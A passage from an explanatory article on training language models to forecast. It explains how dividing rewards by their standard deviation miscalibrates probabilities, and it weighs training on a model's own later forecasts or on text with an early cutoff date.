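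Ye and colleagues derive the general result for questions with any number of answers. If answer k has a true probability of qₖ, and the rewards the model would receive if k happened have a standard deviation of σₖ, training pushes the forecast toward probabilities proportional to

qₖ / (σₖ + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In the vaccine example, σ is 0.14 for yes and 0.06 for no, which turns a correct forecast of 0.30 into a target of about 0.155. Earlier work by Bereket and Leskovec had shown that the division causes overconfidence on yes-or-no questions. With more possible answers, it can also make forecasts too even, or move probability from one answer to another.

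In their experiments, the division made the forecasts too extreme and worsened both the Brier and logarithmic scores, whichever of the two the model was trained on. The share of questions on which the model favoured the right answer hardly changed, so a developer tracking only accuracy would have missed the problem. The remedy is to subtract the average without dividing, as the other forecasting projects described above also do.

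### Training on a model's own later forecasts

Temporal-difference learning could in principle also use unresolved questions. A developer would ask a model for a forecast today, ask again in a year, and train the first answer toward the second. Kim and colleagues used a penalty of this form in their experiment on repeated answers to multiple-choice questions. They computed the cross-entropy between a model's earlier and later probabilities, with the later ones held fixed. The penalty doesn't use correct answers, so the method belongs in the table's column for training without final outcomes.

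As that column would suggest, the training removed drift but did not reliably improve calibration. On a set of science questions, the average gap between the Llama model's confidence and its accuracy was 0.125 for the original model, asked directly. After training, it was 0.194 with one sample answer in the prompt and 0.085 with five. Real forecasts would be a fairer test of the method, because news would arrive between the earlier and later answers and the model could learn from early events, as the forecaster who was too optimistic about the trial does.

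Another option is to reward a model's forecasting process before the outcome is known. *OracleProto* (2026) mentions a system called Echo, whose developers describe training it this way on unresolved events. This approach depends on the rewarded process leading to accurate forecasts, and testing whether it does still requires outcomes.

### Models that know only old text

The limit on horizons depends on when a model's training text ends, and a developer can choose an earlier date. For a model trained only on text written before 2005, a question about 2015 is a real ten-year forecast, and its answer is already known. Such a model could train on thousands of resolved long-range questions, including the last link of each chain of forecasts.

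The model would have much less text to learn from, and every document would need a reliable date, because a page revised in 2012 could reveal what happened. Someone who writes the questions today knows which subjects turned out to matter, so it would be safer to generate the questions automatically from articles of the time.

The outcomes would also be far from independent, since they would all come from the same decade. If the score gaps on any two of n questions have a correlation of ρ, their average is as reliable as one from n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent questions. Even if ρ were only 0.05, 1,000 questions would equal about 20 independent ones, and adding more questions could not raise the number above 20. That would be enough to expose the reversed forecaster, which takes about 10 independent questions, but not the one who says 0.7 instead of 0.6. Models trained on text ending in 1985,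 1995 and 2005 would cover three separate decades and raise the limit to about 60.

A good score would show that a training method can produce sound ten-year forecasts, at least for those decades. The developer could then apply the same method to a current model, using the value of λ that worked best. But the current model would be forecasting a different decade from different text, and its ten-year forecasts would remain unscored.
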